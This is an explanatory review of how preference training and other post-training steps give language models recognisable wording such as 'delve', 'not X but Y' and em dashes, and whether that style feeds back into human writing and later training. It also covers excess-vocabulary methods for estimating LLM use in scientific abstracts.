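# Feedback loops between AI writing style and human language and social norms

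## How a model gets a writing style, and how a loop with human language could form

"Delve" is an old English verb for digging that in modern prose means looking closely into a subject, and it was long rare. In the spring of 2024, readers of scientific papers began to remark that they saw it everywhere, and they traced it to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022. Jeremy Nguyen, a user of X, counted the word in medical and scientific publications and posted the sharp rise. The Decoder's *Statistics on an empty phrase show possible impact of ChatGPT on science* reported his finding and cautioned that correlation is not causation. The investor Paul Graham told followers about an unsolicited email that contained "delve", which he took as a sign that ChatGPT had written it. Nigerian users objected, TheCable reported. On 11 April, *To delve or not to delve*, by the law scholar Andres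 Guadamuz (2024), described a growing controversy over "delve" as an easy way to detect AI text. Guadamuz admitted to some regret, having used the word regularly before the controversy. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) notes that OpenAI acknowledged the overuse that month.

ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM, or "model" for short), a program that developers train to predict text and that can then write, edit and converse. Models learned English from people. People now read, edit and copy what models write, while developers collect new text and human opinions to train the next models. If one generation of models changes how people write, or what they think good writing sounds like, that change could end up in the next generation's training data. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, describe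 a system in which writers adapt to models and models may adapt to language that earlier models have already influenced. The word "delve" is only a small part of this, and it stayed far less common than "explore", as Language Log's *Are LLMs writing PubMed articles?* pointed out. But it is easy to count and isn't tied to a particular topic, so a jump in its use stands out.

### From predicting text to answering questions

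Training begins with pretraining on a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. The model takes a stretch of that text, predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and compares its prediction with the token that actually follows. Türkoğlu's overview for engineers, *Large Language Models* (2026), explains that each comparison adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical weights that determine its output, to reduce the error. To write, the model predicts a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. Pretraining produces a base model, which has no single style in the everyday sense. If it is given the opening of a match report or a contract, it continues in the same style.

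If a model matched its training text perfectly, and the operator drew each word at exactly the predicted odds, rare words would turn up as often as they do in the text. The output tilts towards common wording when the operator's settings favour the likeliest words, or when the text collection is itself lopsided. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* that the text collection is lopsided, and also that predicting the next token favours probable continuations and smooths over unusual ones. The second effect would not occur under the ideal conditions above.

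Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining, and it turns the text predictor into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to produce similar answers. For InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, hired workers wrote such answers. In slides for a course on post-training, the researcher Nathan Lambert shows how it changes the way a model replies. The prompt is an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. A base model would most likely supply a name and keep writing. Tülu 3, an open post-trained model, treats the fragment as a question, answers it in a complete sentence, and adds the unrequested detail that George W. Bush served two terms. Lambert also notes that fine-tuning often teaches a model to repeat specific sequences of tokens,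 which is one way a model can pick up stock phrases.

### How taste becomes training data

Training on example answers has limits, because much of what people like in an answer is hard to write down. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that nobody can state human preferences as an exact formula, so developers collect people's choices and train on those instead. These choices, called preference data, record which of two or more answers a rater preferred. The rater may be a paid worker or an ordinary user who clicks on the better reply. A record is usually a pair of answers to one request, with the preferred one marked. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), warns that this format may hide how strong the preference was. It also hides the reason, since a rater who finds one answer slightly more polished leaves the same mark as a rater who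 has caught a factual error in the other.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes preference training from fine-tuning by its target, which is a ranking rather than a curated answer. This makes a large difference for style. A model can pick up "delve" from fine-tuning only if someone wrote it in an example. Preference training can teach the model to favor the word even if no rater writes it or consciously likes it, as long as answers containing it win somewhat more often than answers without it.

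Developers have two main ways of using these choices to change a model, both based on the same mathematics of paired choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answer raters would pick, so that it can score any answer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to favour high-scoring answers. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, because otherwise it could drift into odd text that happens to score well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, used this method. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a reward model nor new answers from the language model. It trains the model directly on the recorded pairs, making each preferred answer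 more probable relative to the rejected one. A frozen reference model serves as the baseline that limits how far the weights move.

A newer kind of post-training rewards answers that a program can check, such as code that passes a test. *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook (Verma, 2026), says that fine-tuning teaches form, preference training teaches taste, and checkable rewards teach judgment. Preference training gives direct credit for wording, while an exact-match check on a sum does not. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. So if human taste feeds back into models, it most likely enters through preference training.

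InstructGPT learned the preferences of about 40 human raters, most of them English speakers. Increasingly, developers replace some of the human rating with a model judge, which is a model that rates or compares texts. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how the developers of the open model OLMo 3 built 125,000 DPO pairs with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge. For another 125,000, they took a larger model's answer as the preferred one and a much smaller model's answer as the rejected one, without comparing the two. A model judge costs little to use, but it may pass its own biases on to the new model.

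*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes post-training in commercial systems as a continuing process in which developers keep updating the preference data and the reward models. Opinions that raters form this year can therefore influence models trained next year.

It is still uncertain which of these steps produces AI-typical words, which models use far more often than people did before ChatGPT. Juzek and Ward list six candidates: the original text collection, the fine-tuning examples, the model's architecture, algorithms such as the one that splits text into tokens, the genre the user asks for, and the raters. Several of these could contribute at once.

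### Register and social norms

Register is the variety of language that suits a situation, such as the chatty English of a text message or the academic English of a journal. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) places the AI-associated words it tracks, including "delve", in a formal or academic register. A word that is unremarkable in one register can be jarring in another, and Graham's complaint was partly about this. Graham thinks "delve" has no place in spoken English and that people write such words when they want to sound clever. The Nigerian reaction shows that English speakers don't all agree on which words suit which situations.

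A social norm consists of what people do and what they expect and approve of in others. These two parts can differ. For example, most job applicants might send smooth, machine-polished letters while the people who read them think less and less of smoothness. Both parts matter for a feedback loop through training, because what people do ends up as text and what they approve of ends up as preference data.

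### The four links

The loop consists of four steps:

1. Training gives models a recognisable style.
2. People meet that style, in their own chats or in text that others have produced with a model.
3. People's own language changes, or their expectations of other people's language do.
4. The changed text, or the changed judgments, enter the training of later models.

Sourati and colleagues describe much the same loop, in which limited diversity in training produces limited diversity in output, which then shapes users' expectations and norms. A loop exists only if all four steps hold. It would break if people read model prose every day but kept writing as before, or if their writing changed but developers trained on older text and on ratings from people who had hardly seen the style.

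Researchers can test each step separately, and good evidence for one step is little evidence for the others. They can compare model prose with human prose from before ChatGPT, and estimate how much of what people read comes from models. They can give one group of people a model's words and another group different words, then compare how the groups speak or judge afterwards. They can also trace where the text and ratings in a later training set came from.

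Discussions of mutual influence often leave out the step in which human language changed by models becomes training data for later models. *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (2026) describes learning as bidirectional because models train on human text and human language adapts to model output. Both could be true of a model trained only on text from before ChatGPT, but influence would then run from old human writing to the model and on to today's writers, and stop there. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, go further and argue that human and machine language now form one system, so human language can no longer serve as an independent anchor for training. Their data concern whether people adopt a model's words, and they infer that the changed language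 returns to training.

The strength of the loop matters as well as whether it exists. Suppose a model uses a word ten times as often as people do, and people who meet it raise their own use by five per cent. A later model trained only on those people's unaided writing would see the word just five per cent more often, a tiny increase compared with the first model's overuse. But as Yakura and colleagues stress, a handful of models reach a very large number of people, much as broadcasters do, so even a small effect would push many writers the same way. That need not be bad. Thejaswi and colleagues point out that shared conventions can make writing clearer and reduce errors, and they think the hard question is when useful standardisation becomes an excessive loss of variety.

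### What a rising word count can mean

Most people first learned of this subject from a graph showing the rising use of "delve". Three things can contribute to such a rise. A researcher may ask a model for an abstract and paste in the result. A researcher may write "examine", ask a model to polish the draft, and keep the model's change to "delve". Or a researcher may use "delve" without a model's help after months of reading it. Only the third is internalisation, which means using a word or pattern learned from a model when no model is helping.

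Editing is the difficult case, because the writer wrote the draft and at least tolerated the model's changes. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) therefore treats it separately, looking at essays that people had finished before a model revised them. Yakura and colleagues observe that a word can enter a text without entering the writer's vocabulary, and the text alone seldom shows whether the writer has adopted the word. Anderson and colleagues call this problem human-authorship indeterminacy, so they studied unscripted talk, where speakers can't paste anything in.

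Text that people paste from a model and edit can enter later training sets without changing anyone's habits, in which case models are learning from model output. A loop through human language requires people to internalise the style or change what they expect. The rise in a word's use may also have nothing to do with models. Use of "Omicron" rose sharply because of a virus, and other words become more or less common over decades for no obvious reason, as Language Log noted of "explore" and "investigate" in medical abstracts.

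### Feedback that reinforces and feedback that corrects

Even a complete loop could either amplify a change or counteract it. A path across a lawn forms through reinforcing feedback. A few walkers flatten the grass, and the flattened strip draws more walkers, who wear it deeper. Adjusting a shower is an example of correcting feedback. When the water is too hot, the bather turns the tap towards cold. If the pipe is long, the bather may overshoot, but each turn still counteracts the error.

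AI style could follow either pattern. Readers might grow used to it and rate it highly as ordinary good prose, so that later models produce more of it. Or they might learn to spot it, avoid it in their own writing and rate it lower. Juzek and Ward raise both possibilities, noting that public awareness of overused words could change later rounds of human feedback, and that today's language, overused words included, will become training text for future models. "Delve" did later fall from favour, which fits correction. But correction depends on people noticing the habit, and "delve" was easy to notice. A repeated sentence rhythm or a fondness for tidy paragraphs is much harder to spot.

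Whether a style gets corrected also depends on the raters. Acclimated raters, people whose taste has changed through earlier exposure to AI text, might see no need to correct it, just as a bather used to very hot water feels no need to turn it down. Their choices could then produce lock-in, where a style persists because it has shaped the judgments that could have corrected it. Lock-in would also require that the raters' taste move towards the style rather than away from it, that developers train on their choices, and that nothing else in the training, such as older text or raters with little exposure, be strong enough to offset those choices.

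## How training on human preferences produces AI-typical wording

Juzek and Ward listed six possible causes of overuse. Raters' preferences now have the most evidence of the six, though less than one might expect for such a well-known habit. Companies publish little about who their raters are or what they chose. Researchers have therefore studied the models without that data, often using Meta's Llama models because Meta released versions from before and after post-training.

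In their first paper, on "delve", Juzek and Ward started with 21 words that had spiked in PubMed's biomedical abstracts for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT-3.5 also overused. The words were far rarer in Wikipedia, news text and older abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, so ChatGPT was probably not just reproducing the patterns of text it was trained on. To test whether architecture was the cause, they compared two Llama 2 models with the same architecture, a base model and a chat model, by measuring how well each predicted 10,000 human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites of them. The base model scored 1.62 on the human abstracts and 1.63 on the rewrites, while the chat model scored 1.05 and 0.89 (lower scores mean better prediction). Something in Meta's post-training had moved Llama towards the style of another company's model, although the test could not show that the 21 words accounted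 for the difference.

Juzek and Ward also asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without AI-typical words. Participants slightly preferred the abstracts without them, but the margin could easily be chance. The preference was clearer when the abstract with these words opened with "delve", perhaps because some participants already knew the word's reputation. The design was also flawed, because Juzek and Ward had told ChatGPT to include particular words, and an abstract reads badly when a required word such as "surpasses" doesn't fit the research.

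### Llama before and after post-training

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried again with a better design. They took 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were common, and cut each in half. Two versions of a small model, Llama 3.2-3B, then continued each abstract from its first half. The Base version had only been pretrained, while the Instruct version had also had post-training, including direct preference optimisation. Each wrote more than two million words. Juzek and Ward compared how often the two versions used each word, and the table gives some of the largest increases from Base to Instruct.

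| Word | Base, per million words | Instruct, per million words | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced (adjective) | 0.6 | 51.4 | 8,343% |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 4,794% |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 | 3,194% |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 | 3,124% |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 2,829% |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 2,591% |

The percentages for the rarest words are unreliable, because 0.6 per million is only one or two occurrences in a collection of this size, and a single extra one would have made the increase much smaller. "Radar" is on the list because several of the abstracts were about radar, and Instruct kept to the subject where Base did not. But the overall pattern is hard to attribute to chance. Instruct used 814 words significantly more than Base did, and it used 813 of those significantly more than the human authors had in the real second halves. The list also includes 28 of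 the 32 words that earlier research had named as typical of AI.

The difference between base models and post-trained models goes well beyond vocabulary. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave base models and their post-trained counterparts the same human-written openings to continue. The AI-text detector Pangram flagged 9.2 per cent of the base models' continuations and 98.5 per cent of the post-trained models' continuations.

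None of this shows which part of post-training is responsible, because Instruct was also trained on example answers and for safety. Juzek and Ward blame preference training mainly because nobody had shown that the other parts cause overuse. That is a fairly weak reason, so they went on to test raters directly.

### What raters chose

For the test they needed pairs of texts that said the same thing with more or fewer of the suspect words. They gave each word a score based on its increase between the two versions of Llama:

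score(w) = (1/1000) × 100 × (f_Instruct(w) − f_Base(w)) / f_Base(w)

Here f is the word's frequency per million words. The fraction times 100 is the percentage increase, and dividing by 1,000 keeps the numbers small. "Underscore" scores about 2.8, while "of", which rose by 2 per cent, scores 0.002. A text's score is the sum of its words' scores.

Llama Instruct then wrote 500 versions of an abstract for each of 50 papers from keywords, and this time nobody forced any words into them. Juzek and Ward discarded versions containing notorious words such as "delve" so that participants' suspicions would not spoil the test again. They paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring versions for each paper and kept the 30 pairs that differed most. The high versions averaged 7.2 and the low ones 1.7, at almost the same length.

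Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people in English-speaking parts of the Global South, because AI companies often hire raters there. Nine in ten were from Africa. Many failed the attention checks or clicked faster than anyone could read, so the researchers dropped nearly half the participants, which left 4,039 ratings. The remaining participants chose the version with more of the suspect words 52.4 per cent of the time.

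A slight preference is the best guess, but the data do not rule out no preference at all. If participants had chosen at random, the probability of so large a difference would be below 1 per cent according to a chi-square test. But the test assumes that all ratings are independent, and each participant supplied up to 20 of them. Juzek and Ward also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. It gave the same estimate, 0.524, which they report as highly significant. However, that result compares the estimate with zero, and no preference would be 0.5. Their figures imply a standard error of about 0.016, so the estimate is only one and a half standard errors above 0.5.

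A single use of "nuanced" adds 8.3 to a text's score, so pairs with the word in the high version had the widest gaps. Yet raters chose the high version in those pairs only 46.6 per cent of the time, against 54.5 per cent in the rest. Juzek and Ward had not planned this comparison and want more data before trusting it. They suspect that the word stood out, as "delve" had. If so, the participants disliked the word whose use had grown most in Llama's post-training. Timing may explain the mismatch, since Meta's raters made their choices earlier, perhaps before many readers connected "nuanced" with chatbots. A company that collected choices now might train its model to avoid the word.

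### How a small preference can become a large habit

The mathematics of preference training shows how a lean as small as 52 to 48 might explain a word becoming 29 times as common, as "underscore" did.

The Bradley-Terry model, the usual way to turn choices into scores, gives each answer a number, its reward. The chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

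P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Turned round, the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. For a 52.4 per cent preference it is ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096.

Training then looks for the model that earns the highest average reward, minus the penalty for moving away from the reference model. That penalty is a number β (beta) times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point. This problem has an exact solution, which Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, set out along with its link to direct preference optimisation:

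p_new(y) ∝ p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The trained model's probability of an answer y is proportional to the reference model's probability times a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Training therefore multiplies the odds of the preferred answer over another by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their rewards. A gap of 0.096 multiplies the odds by about 2.6 when β is 0.1 and by about 6.8 when β is 0.05.

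If the reference model wrote the preferred version half the time, the trained model would write it 72 per cent of the time at the weaker amplification and 87 per cent at the stronger. A model that only copied the raters would write it 52.4 per cent of the time. Training goes further because it rewards the winning answer each time, even if that kind of answer wins only slightly more often than it loses. If the reference model started at 1 per cent, the trained model would end at 2.6 and 6.5 per cent respectively.

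This calculation is an illustration, not an estimate for any one word. The paired abstracts differed in many words, and the gap of 0.096 is for the whole text. If four words contributed equally, each would account for 0.024, and training at β = 0.1 would raise the odds of each by only 27 per cent. The formula produces the rise in "underscore" only if that word accounts for the entire gap and β is near 0.03. The raters' lean is also uncertain. Two standard errors either way gives a range of about 49 to 56 per cent, which at β = 0.1 corresponds to anything from a modest fall in the odds to a ninefold rise or a little more. Real training also seldom reaches the exact optimum. The arithmetic therefore makes the explanation plausible, but evidence that it happened has to come from actual preference data.

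### "Not X, but Y"

*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) extends Juzek and Ward's explanation from words to the sentence pattern "not X but Y". Epanorthosis is the classical name for correcting oneself for emphasis. The paper argues that preference training could make a construction more common, just as it can a word. It presents this as an inference, since its measurements don't compare models before and after preference training.

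Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, made that comparison for the Mandarin version of the pattern. Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as a collection of human writing. Most of the uses were correct, but in about half of them the contrast served no purpose. For example, one commentary on Lionel Messi's World Cup title denied that it came from finally winning, which nobody had claimed.

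Peng and colleagues then tested programs that stand in for human taste. They gave five reward models the original "not X, but Y" and a reordered "Y, not X". When the contrast wasn't needed, three of the five scored the original higher in 68 to 77 per cent of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. A fourth showed a weaker tendency in the same direction, while the fifth tended to score the reordered version higher. Two model judges also favoured keeping an unneeded contrast over simply stating Y, though one did so only slightly. Neither favoured the contrast more when the context called for it.

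The more direct evidence comes from public preference data for two open models. Preferred answers contained the construction more often than rejected ones, by about 15 per cent in the data for Tülu 3 and 27 per cent in the data for OLMo 2. The construction also became more frequent in the output of both model families after preference training.

The construction had already become more frequent after supervised fine-tuning in all five model families that Peng and colleagues examined. This casts doubt on Juzek and Ward's assumption that the other parts of post-training don't contribute to AI-typical wording, at least if words behave like constructions. Peng and colleagues call their training evidence observational because they did not retrain a model with the construction removed from its data. Most of the open models still used the construction less than people do after post-training, so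 the open training recipes don't reproduce whatever makes commercial models use it far more than people do.

### Typicality bias

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general explanation of why preference training narrows the range of a model's output. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process, so raters might favour conventional text even when it is no better than the alternative. The paper calls this tendency typicality bias.

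To put this into the mathematics they need a measure of how typical a text is, and they use the probability that a base model assigns to it. A base model has learned from an enormous amount of writing, so ordinary wording gets a high probability. They then split the reward into two parts:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log p_base(y)

The first part is the real quality of the answer. The second is its typicality, with a weight α (alpha) that says how much typicality counts. (The full formula has a noise term as well, which cancels out.) Putting this reward into the solution from the previous calculation, with the base model as the reference, gives:

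p_new(y) ∝ p_base(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If α is above zero, the exponent γ (gamma) is above one, and raising probabilities to a power above one makes the large ones larger at the expense of the small. For example, if the base model tells three equally good jokes about coffee 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time, the trained model tells them 65.8, 23.7 and 10.5 per cent of the time when γ is 2. When γ is 5, it tells the first joke 92 per cent of the time, even if no rater finds that joke funnier. When answers are equally good, the trained model favours the most typical ones. This leads to mode collapse, in which a model keeps returning to a few of the many answers it could give.

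The estimate of α comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with the same correctness rating. The answer to which the base model gave the higher average log-probability per token tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. When the gap in typicality between two answers grew by one standard deviation, the odds that raters found the more typical one more helpful rose by 42 to 47 per cent. A second analysis of all 28,283 pairs, adjusted for correctness, gave somewhat lower α values of 0.46 and 0.49.

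This is good evidence that raters reward something correlated with typicality. It is less clear that they reward typicality itself, because correctness, which the analysis holds constant, is only one part of quality. A clear, well-organised answer may be both more helpful and more probable, and the analysis would count a preference for it as bias. In a further check on four other preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 52 to 62 per cent of pairs, but this check doesn't control for quality at all.

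The estimate and the formula for γ also use different scales, since the estimate uses the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Putting 0.57 straight into the formula with β at 0.1 gives a γ of 6.7, which is extreme. For a 200-token answer, the equivalent weight on the whole answer is 0.57 divided by 200, which gives a γ of about 1.03. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect much better than its strength.

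Supervised fine-tuning can also reduce variety. Skobelev and colleagues cite research in which some model families lost most of their diversity at that stage and others during preference training. In their experiments, fine-tuning on enough human answers brought models close to the human level of variety, whether they had started with too little or too much. Zhang and colleagues recovered some of the lost range by changing only the prompt, so post-training had evidently not erased it.

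Typicality bias is a better explanation for the sameness of AI writing than for its frequent use of "nuanced". Llama Base used that word about once in two million words. Sharpening favours wording to which the base model already assigns high probability, so it could make "nuanced" more common only in the few places where the word was already a leading candidate. For a large rise, raters must favour the word, or example answers must use it often, for some other reason. But typicality depends on the base model's training text, so if that text fills up with AI prose, typicality bias could come to favour words like "nuanced" too.

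### Why would raters like these words?

One early suggestion, made by the journalist Alex Hern in April 2024 and summarised by Willison (2024), was that "delve" might come from the dialect of the workers who rate AI answers. AI companies often outsource this work to countries like Nigeria, where formal writing has a slightly different vocabulary, so raters there could find a word normal even if it sounds stilted in California.

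The idea is reasonable but so far has little support. In their "delve" paper, Juzek and Ward searched the International Corpus of English, which collects samples of English from many countries, and found no variety in which the 21 words were especially common. This was a weak test because most of the samples run to about a million words, and "delve" appeared in PubMed abstracts in 2020 at a rate of only 0.58 per million. Even if Nigerians used it several times as often, a sample of that size might contain only two or three examples. The 2025 experiment doesn't settle the matter either, because it had no comparison group from Britain or the United States. Dialect would be a partial explanation at best, since *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) identifies AI-associated words in languages from well outside the English-speaking world, which Nigerian English can hardly explain.

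Juzek and Ward lean towards raters' working conditions as the explanation. A rater with little time and an unfamiliar text may take a learned-sounding word as a sign of quality, since checking the content is slower. They note that fluent writing used to be a fair sign of careful thought, until models made it a poor one. Ironically, they add, raters' trust in that sign may have given the models their vocabulary.

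Their experiment reveals little about the effect of hurry, because they discarded the fastest ratings and paid about $15 an hour. Evidence from a better-run rating project is mixed. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes annotators who were told to concentrate on substance and who wrote down reasons for their choices. Only 5.9 per cent of those reasons mentioned style. Good instructions may well help, but people often can't say what swayed them, and a rater wouldn't think to write down a lean of two or three percentage points towards certain words.

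A third possibility is that post-training may have picked up an ordinary generational shift in language and sped it up enormously. Almost all of the 21 words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT appeared, raters tend to be young, and younger speakers usually lead changes in a language. A generational shift would help explain why these words rose and not others, but some kind of amplification is still needed to explain the size of the jump. Comparing older and younger raters on the same pairs would be a simple test, which Juzek and Ward leave to future research along with the tests of region and working conditions.

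### Em dashes and markdown

The em dash, the long dash that joins or interrupts clauses, is probably the best-known sign of AI writing after "delve". The leading proposal, from Freeburg (2026) in *The Last Fingerprint*, traces the habit to training text written in markdown, a simple notation that uses hyphens, asterisks and number signs for lists, bold type and headings. Much of the technical writing on the web is in markdown, and Freeburg suggests that models learn from it to mark boundaries with dashes. When a user asks for plain prose, the headings and bullet points disappear, but the em dash remains because it is also normal punctuation. Post-training then strengthens or weakens the habit.

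Freeburg had twelve models from five companies write essays of about 1,000 words, with and without an instruction to avoid markdown. The instruction removed nearly all the headings and lists, but its effect on em dashes varied widely. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words to 9.1, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 9.1 to 0.2. Two Llama models used none with or without the instruction. In a further test, GPT-4.1 was told not to use em dashes at all and still produced almost four per 1,000 words. Human writers varied just as much, with eight published essays ranging from 0.3 to 17 and averaging 3.2.

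Freeburg could compare a model before and after post-training only for Llama 3.1 8B. The base version produced four em dashes in about 8,200 words, and the post-trained version produced none in about 9,200. With so few dashes, this is only weak evidence against the idea that post-training simply amplifies em dash use. But the large differences between companies' models suggest that post-training can either increase or decrease it.

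The markdown part of the account is harder to test because it fits either result. If a model uses many em dashes, post-training amplified the habit, and if it uses few, post-training suppressed it. Freeburg concedes this and suggests that a model trained mostly on books or speech would be a fairer test. But using books would complicate the test, because the software engineer Sean Goedecke has proposed that models picked up the em dash from digitised nineteenth-century literature, which is full of them. Raters may also think that em dashes look educated, as they may think the word "underscore" does. Freeburg objects that other marks of educated prose, such as semicolons, are not as hard to suppress with instructions, but the experiment did not count semicolons.

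OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4 used 1.4 em dashes per 1,000 words, compared with 10.6 for GPT-4.1. Freeburg takes the drop as a sign that OpenAI noticed the habit and reduced it, and cites chief executive Sam Altman's statement that the company had adjusted ChatGPT's use of em dashes in response to users' preferences.

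## AI-typical words in written text

If people write with models, the words that post-training favours should turn up in what they publish. Researchers have looked for these words mainly in scientific papers, because databases such as PubMed hold millions of dated abstracts from well before ChatGPT. Nobody knows which abstracts a model helped to write, and programs that classify individual texts are unreliable when a person has edited the model's output. The main studies therefore estimate what share of the texts in a collection were written or edited with a model, without identifying which ones.

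### Counting excess words

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, adapted a method from studies of the Covid pandemic. Those studies compared the number of deaths with the number expected from earlier years and called the surplus excess mortality. Kobak and colleagues made the same comparison for word frequencies in 15.1 million English PubMed abstracts from 2010 to 2024.

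For each word and year, they compute the share of abstracts that contain the word at least once. They then project that share forward from the last two years before ChatGPT could have had much effect:

expected share in 2024 = share in 2022 + 2 × (share in 2022 − share in 2021)

If a word became less common between 2021 and 2022, the calculation assumes that its share would have stayed at the 2022 level, which keeps the estimate of the surplus cautious. It leaves out 2023 because language models may already have affected that year's text. The surplus is the observed share minus the expected share.

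Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, measured how often the word "enhance" appeared in the full text of articles from the publisher MDPI. It appeared in 28.1 per cent of articles in 2021 and 29.2 per cent in 2022. At that pace, it would have reached 31.4 per cent in 2024, but it reached 52.1 per cent.

If models alone caused the surplus, they must have processed at least 20.7 per cent of the 2024 articles. The true share is probably higher, because a model can edit an article without adding "enhance", and some of the articles it edited would have contained the word anyway. Kobak and colleagues therefore call the gap a lower bound.

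Common words give the most useful lower bounds on the share of abstracts processed with a language model. In PubMed abstracts, "delves" was 28 times as frequent in 2024 as expected, but it was still too rare to show much about how many authors used a model. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. To get a higher bound, Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts that contained any word from a set. The gap between the observed and expected shares was 13.6 points for a set of 291 rarer words and 13.4 points for a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights". They averaged the two gaps and concluded that at least 13.5 per cent of 2024 abstracts had been processed with a model.

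They also ran the calculation for earlier years to see whether such surges are normal. "Zika" was 40 times as frequent as expected in 2017, and in 2021 there were 190 excess words, nearly all connected with Covid. In 2024 there were 454, nearly all of them verbs, adjectives and other style words that would fit a paper on any subject. An event like an epidemic wouldn't explain a rise in words such as "underscores".

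Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, ran a stricter check by adapting the method to Korean and applying it to years before ChatGPT, when the correct result is zero. The method gave 0.1 to 2.2 points for single words and at most 2.9 for sets of words, so a gap of a point or two means little, but a gap of 13 is hard to dismiss. Lee found nothing unusual in Korean abstracts from 2023. By 2026, the verb *sisahada* ("suggest") appeared in 21.4 per cent of abstracts, against an expected 5.3 per cent, and the lower bound from a set of words had reached 33 per cent.

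### From a lower bound to an estimate

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, try to estimate the share itself, which they define as the share of sentences that a model has substantially changed. They measure word frequencies in human papers from 2020 and in text that they had a model produce, and treat new papers as a mixture of the two:

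observed frequency = (1 − α) × human frequency + α × model frequency

Suppose a word appears in 2 per cent of human sentences and 10 per cent of model sentences. If it appears in 4 per cent of the sentences in new papers, the share of model sentences, α, is 25 per cent. Other words will give slightly different answers, so Liang and colleagues look for the α that best fits the whole vocabulary. On test mixtures with a known share of model text, the error stayed below 3.5 percentage points. By September 2024 the estimate was 22.5 per cent of sentences in computer science abstracts and 7.7 per cent in mathematics. The method's weakness is that it needs sample model text for comparison, and nobody knows which models and prompts scientists use. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) point out in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* that two studies relying on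 such text put the share in computer science abstracts from early 2024 at 18 and 35 per cent.

Their own method uses no model-generated text and begins by raising the lower bound on the share of abstracts that models worked on. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50 per cent of biomedical abstracts, against an expected 33 per cent without models. Models could add "these" only to the 67 per cent of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it. The 17-point increase is a quarter of that 67 per cent, so models must have worked on at least 25 per cent of abstracts.

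They then look for a set of words large enough that almost every text a model has edited contains at least one of them. The lower bound for such a set should be close to the true share. But if the set is too large, almost every human text also contains one of the words, and the calculation becomes unstable. Holzwarth and colleagues tried sets of many sizes and kept the one that gave the highest bound without too much statistical error. In simulations where the true share was known, the result was within two percentage points of it.

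By this method, an estimated 53 per cent of abstracts in a set of 1.19 million biomedical papers showed use of a language model in 2025. For full papers, the estimate is 77 per cent over the year and 89 per cent in December. A paper counts even if only one paragraph was edited with a model. Use varies by section, and in passages of equal length from December the estimate was 68 per cent for Discussion sections and 32 per cent for Methods.

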